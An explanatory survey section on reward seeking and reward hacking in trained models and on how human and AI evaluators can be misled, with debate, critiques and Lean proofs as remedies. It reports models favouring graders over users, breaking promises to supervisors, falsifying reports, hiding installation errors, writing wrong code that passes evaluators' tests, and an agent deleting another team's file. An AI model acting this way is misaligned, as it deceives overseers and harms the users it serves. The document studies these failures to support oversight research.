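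Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model cares more about its grader or its users by changing what it believed each of them prefers. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model cares more about the grader than about users.

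The design requires the grader's preferences to conflict with the users'. A model that reads only that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right aim in nearly every comparison, but on three of four tests it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that the training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

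They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. But the trend toward the grader was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests.

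In a more worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

With longer training, the model's honesty depended more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. When it did believe this, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so longer training didn't simply make the model less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar result.

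Models that have learned to cheat also seem to become more reward-seeking. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Longer training may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the main finding with Olmo 3, the open model family from the studies of variety. The effect didn't appear when comparing copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Olmo 3 and the model in the original study differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

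The usual remedy for bad generalisation is to add training cases in which the competing rules disagree, but this may not work if reward-seeking does develop. A model that follows the rule "do whatever the grader rewards" adapts to every new case. It scores as well as an honest model when the grader is right and better when the grader is wrong.

### Why some traits spread

Researchers have also begun to work out which traits reinforcement learning strengthens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a small training step of size $\eta$, the share $T$ of answers with some trait changes by about

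$$\Delta T \approx \eta \, \mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait}, \text{reward})$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait receive higher rewards on average than answers without it, for whatever reason. In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait was correlated with quality. The trait still spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative, and both changes closely followed the equation.

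Suppose 20% of a model's answers use a shortcut and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016$, so a step with $\eta = 1$ raises the share to about 21.6%. If the advantage lasts for 50 steps, the share reaches 97%. Fixing the grader so that the shortcut earns no extra reward would stop it from spreading but wouldn't remove it. To remove it, developers would have to make answers that use the shortcut earn less than the others.

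On this account, reward hacking isn't inevitable, but a small, steady advantage is enough to make it common, and longer training then makes it worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, so variety, which usually helps models generalise, could also make reward seeking more common.

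The same process can spread good traits. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

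### How often released models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives some of the results, with the highest figure taken from Faisal.

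| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ almost eightfold among these three Google models alone, so cheating evidently depends heavily on how developers make a model. It also doesn't simply rise with capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available. These results are good evidence against the claim that frequent cheating is unavoidable.

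A cheating rate of 0.8% isn't evidence that the rate can reach zero. At that rate, a model that does a million similar tasks would cheat on about 8,000 of them. Even a model that never cheated in 1,000 test runs could have a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

The damage could also grow while the rate stays the same. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its own evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one, without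 relying on a judge. This makes counting more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

A low rate can also have two explanations, as the experiment with promises shows. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked fairly trustworthy in a test where it believed this. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may be honest, or may have learned that graders penalise cheating. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or find tasks that it doesn't think anyone is grading.

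The tracker's figures also don't show that preference learning causes the cheating. Developers usually combine preference learning with other kinds of training, and a test of the finished model can't separate their effects. The o3 training run was meant to improve capabilities, so its results are better evidence about reinforcement learning against a grader in general than about learning from people's comparisons. To find the cause, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without each kind of training and compare how often the copies cheat.

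## Studies of human evaluators

Researchers can measure reward hacking when they already know the right answers. In ordinary RLHF, people have to judge the answers. Casper and colleagues classify two problems with relying on human judges as fundamental: people can't evaluate difficult work well, even with perfect information and plenty of time, and they can be misled.

Either claim can be true without the other. Someone may be unable to follow an honest proof, or may be fooled about something they could easily have checked. Both claims matter most for work that is beyond all human ability, but they are hard to test there. Researchers need an answer key to score evaluators, so they use tasks that some person or program can check. Their evidence about work no one can check is therefore indirect.

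### Missed errors and misplaced approval

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of long passages. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their human writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Evaluators with no time limit found the planted flaw 27% of the time. But they were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so they may have missed some flaws because they read too little. The flaws were also designed to be hard to spot, so the figure may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

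Two years later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes evaluators' mistakes worse. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

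| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests, and the models had learned to write wrong programs that passed them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, though it often failed the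 evaluators' tests.

Lack of time explains part of the high error rate. The passages are about 3,700 words long, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and the answer key came from people who had no time limit. Lack of time doesn't explain the increase in the error rate, though, because evaluators had the same limit before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

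Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The study is good evidence that people can be misled under ordinary conditions, but not that people can't judge such work, since others had judged it correctly with more time. (The programming reward was also an imitation of human judgement, not a model trained on it, so that case isn't quite standard RLHF.)

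### When hiding an error looks like not making one

Evaluators can also make mistakes because they see only part of what happened. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw flat images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same as reaching it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI assistant can try to install some software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can also switch off error messages, and a failed installation then leaves no trace. An empty log could therefore mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried.

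Suppose an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure. With made-up values for each outcome, the evaluator's estimates are:

| What happened | True value | Log | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 10 | Success message | 10 |
| Installation failed openly | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −8 | Empty | −0.8 |
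| Assistant didn't try | 0 | Empty | −0.8 |

If half of all attempts succeed, installing openly is worth $(10-4)/2 = 3$ on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth $(10-8)/2 = 1$. But the evaluator's estimates for hiding errors average $(10-0.8)/2 = 4.6$. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns these estimates, so it trains the assistant to hide its errors even if the evaluator makes no careless mistakes.

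A more suspicious evaluator would prevent it. In this example, open installation does better once the evaluator believes that more than half of empty logs hide a failure. But if successful installations normally leave an empty log, too much suspicion teaches the assistant to fill the log with detail that nobody wants, because otherwise it looks as if it did nothing even when it did its job properly.

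Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, as long as the same events always produce the same log. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the evaluator's average estimate. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

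If a policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to look good. The result also applies to Direct Preference Optimization.

One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator saw and would conclude from it. This removes some of the errors, but it can't always recover what the evaluator wants. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the comparisons show only that their average value is 10. Both could be worth 10, or a success with error messages on could be worth 0 and one with them off could be worth 20. More comparisons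 of these logs can't rule out the second pair of values, under which hiding error messages would be the right policy.

Lang and colleagues tried the remedy on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three of them, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the data hadn't determined which policy was best.

The 2023 survey classified partial observability as tractable, which is true in the sense that developers can show evaluators more of the log or let them ask questions. If what evaluators can see is fixed, however, the ambiguity is as fundamental as the undetermined constant in Bradley-Terry scores, and more harmful. The survey also notes that evaluators with full information but no time to read it are in much the same position. This would be true of most evaluators given a million-line log, so showing them more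 of the log works only if they have help reading it.

### Written critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries and showed evaluators eight critiques of each summary. With this help, evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%. They didn't seem to be accepting bad criticism, because the summaries' writers considered 71% of the evaluators' critiques valid with help and 73% without.

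Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, although that work was also harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that models were getting better at explaining all the flaws they could detect, and detecting a flaw without explaining it isn't much use to a human evaluator.

Evaluators are especially hard to help when the system they are checking is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this difficulty in two studies. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who approves every answer is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors. To help, extra advice has to make that person more suspicious of the wrong answers without making them reject many of the right ones.

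### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to check the points in dispute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right statement half the time, didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

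Debate clearly beat the adviser, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, did better at 65.3%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found a similar pattern. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, and a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. After debates, AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

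AI judges don't always benefit from debate, however. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

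Where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single independent critique may help someone judging finished answers as much as a full debate would.

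### Learning from a weaker judge

A strong model trained by a weak judge can sometimes become more accurate than the judge. Suppose the judge is a weak model that labels yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. No simple rule reproduces random errors, so a strong model that fits a simple rule to the labels can become more accurate than they are. If the judge instead gets every question about negative numbers wrong, the strong model can learn that mistake as easily as the truth. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

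*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. A Gemini model was trained on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model judging its solutions. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the stronger model's accuracy to 72.6%, but its accuracy then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

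Adding a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later fall. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the fall probably matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but some valid objections may need more space. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the debaters. They studied an AI judge, and nobody has yet shown that the same method keeps human judges from being fooled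 over a long training run.

### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

For some tasks, developers can avoid relying on anyone's judgement of the work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

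They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without anyone having to understand the argument or trust its author. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

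Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. A persuasive tone has no effect on the kernel, but a bug in it could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models found several such bugs in 2026. Breitner then led work on a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the developers also wrote a version in another programming language to guard against faults in the software used to build the checker. Developers can fix a bug in a checker and recheck every old proof, but human judgement is much harder to correct.

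People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that isn't the intended one. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof proved exactly that statement.

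Most questions about what people value can't be stated formally enough for a proof checker to verify an answer. Nobody can write such a statement of what makes a summary fair or a piece of advice wise. Developers can formalise parts of a problem, for example by proving that a program never gives a patient more than a certain dose of a drug. But the proof would be valid even if they chose the wrong limit. It doesn't show that the dose is safe, which depends on medical evidence, or that the treatment is worth its side effects, which depends partly on what the patient wants.

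### Where the limit lies

The limit on judging difficult work is primarily a limit of unaided human judgement, and it isn't specific to RLHF. No one can check 17 million lines by reading them, and people miss well-hidden flaws in much shorter texts. In training that used no human feedback, Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool an AI judge. Wen and colleagues' models mostly stopped misleading people when the same kind of training rewarded correct answers. Any method that trains a system to satisfy a judge who can be fooled can have this problem.

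The limit also does not apply to all oversight, because formal proofs let people trust work they cannot check themselves. Many tasks fall between these cases, because they have no formal statement but critics or debaters can help with them. For those tasks the limit is unsolved, and the results so far are modest. The help also has to improve as the systems being overseen improve, and a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, described by Elasky and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. It compared several kinds of oversight in four games, including debate, and found that all of them succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.
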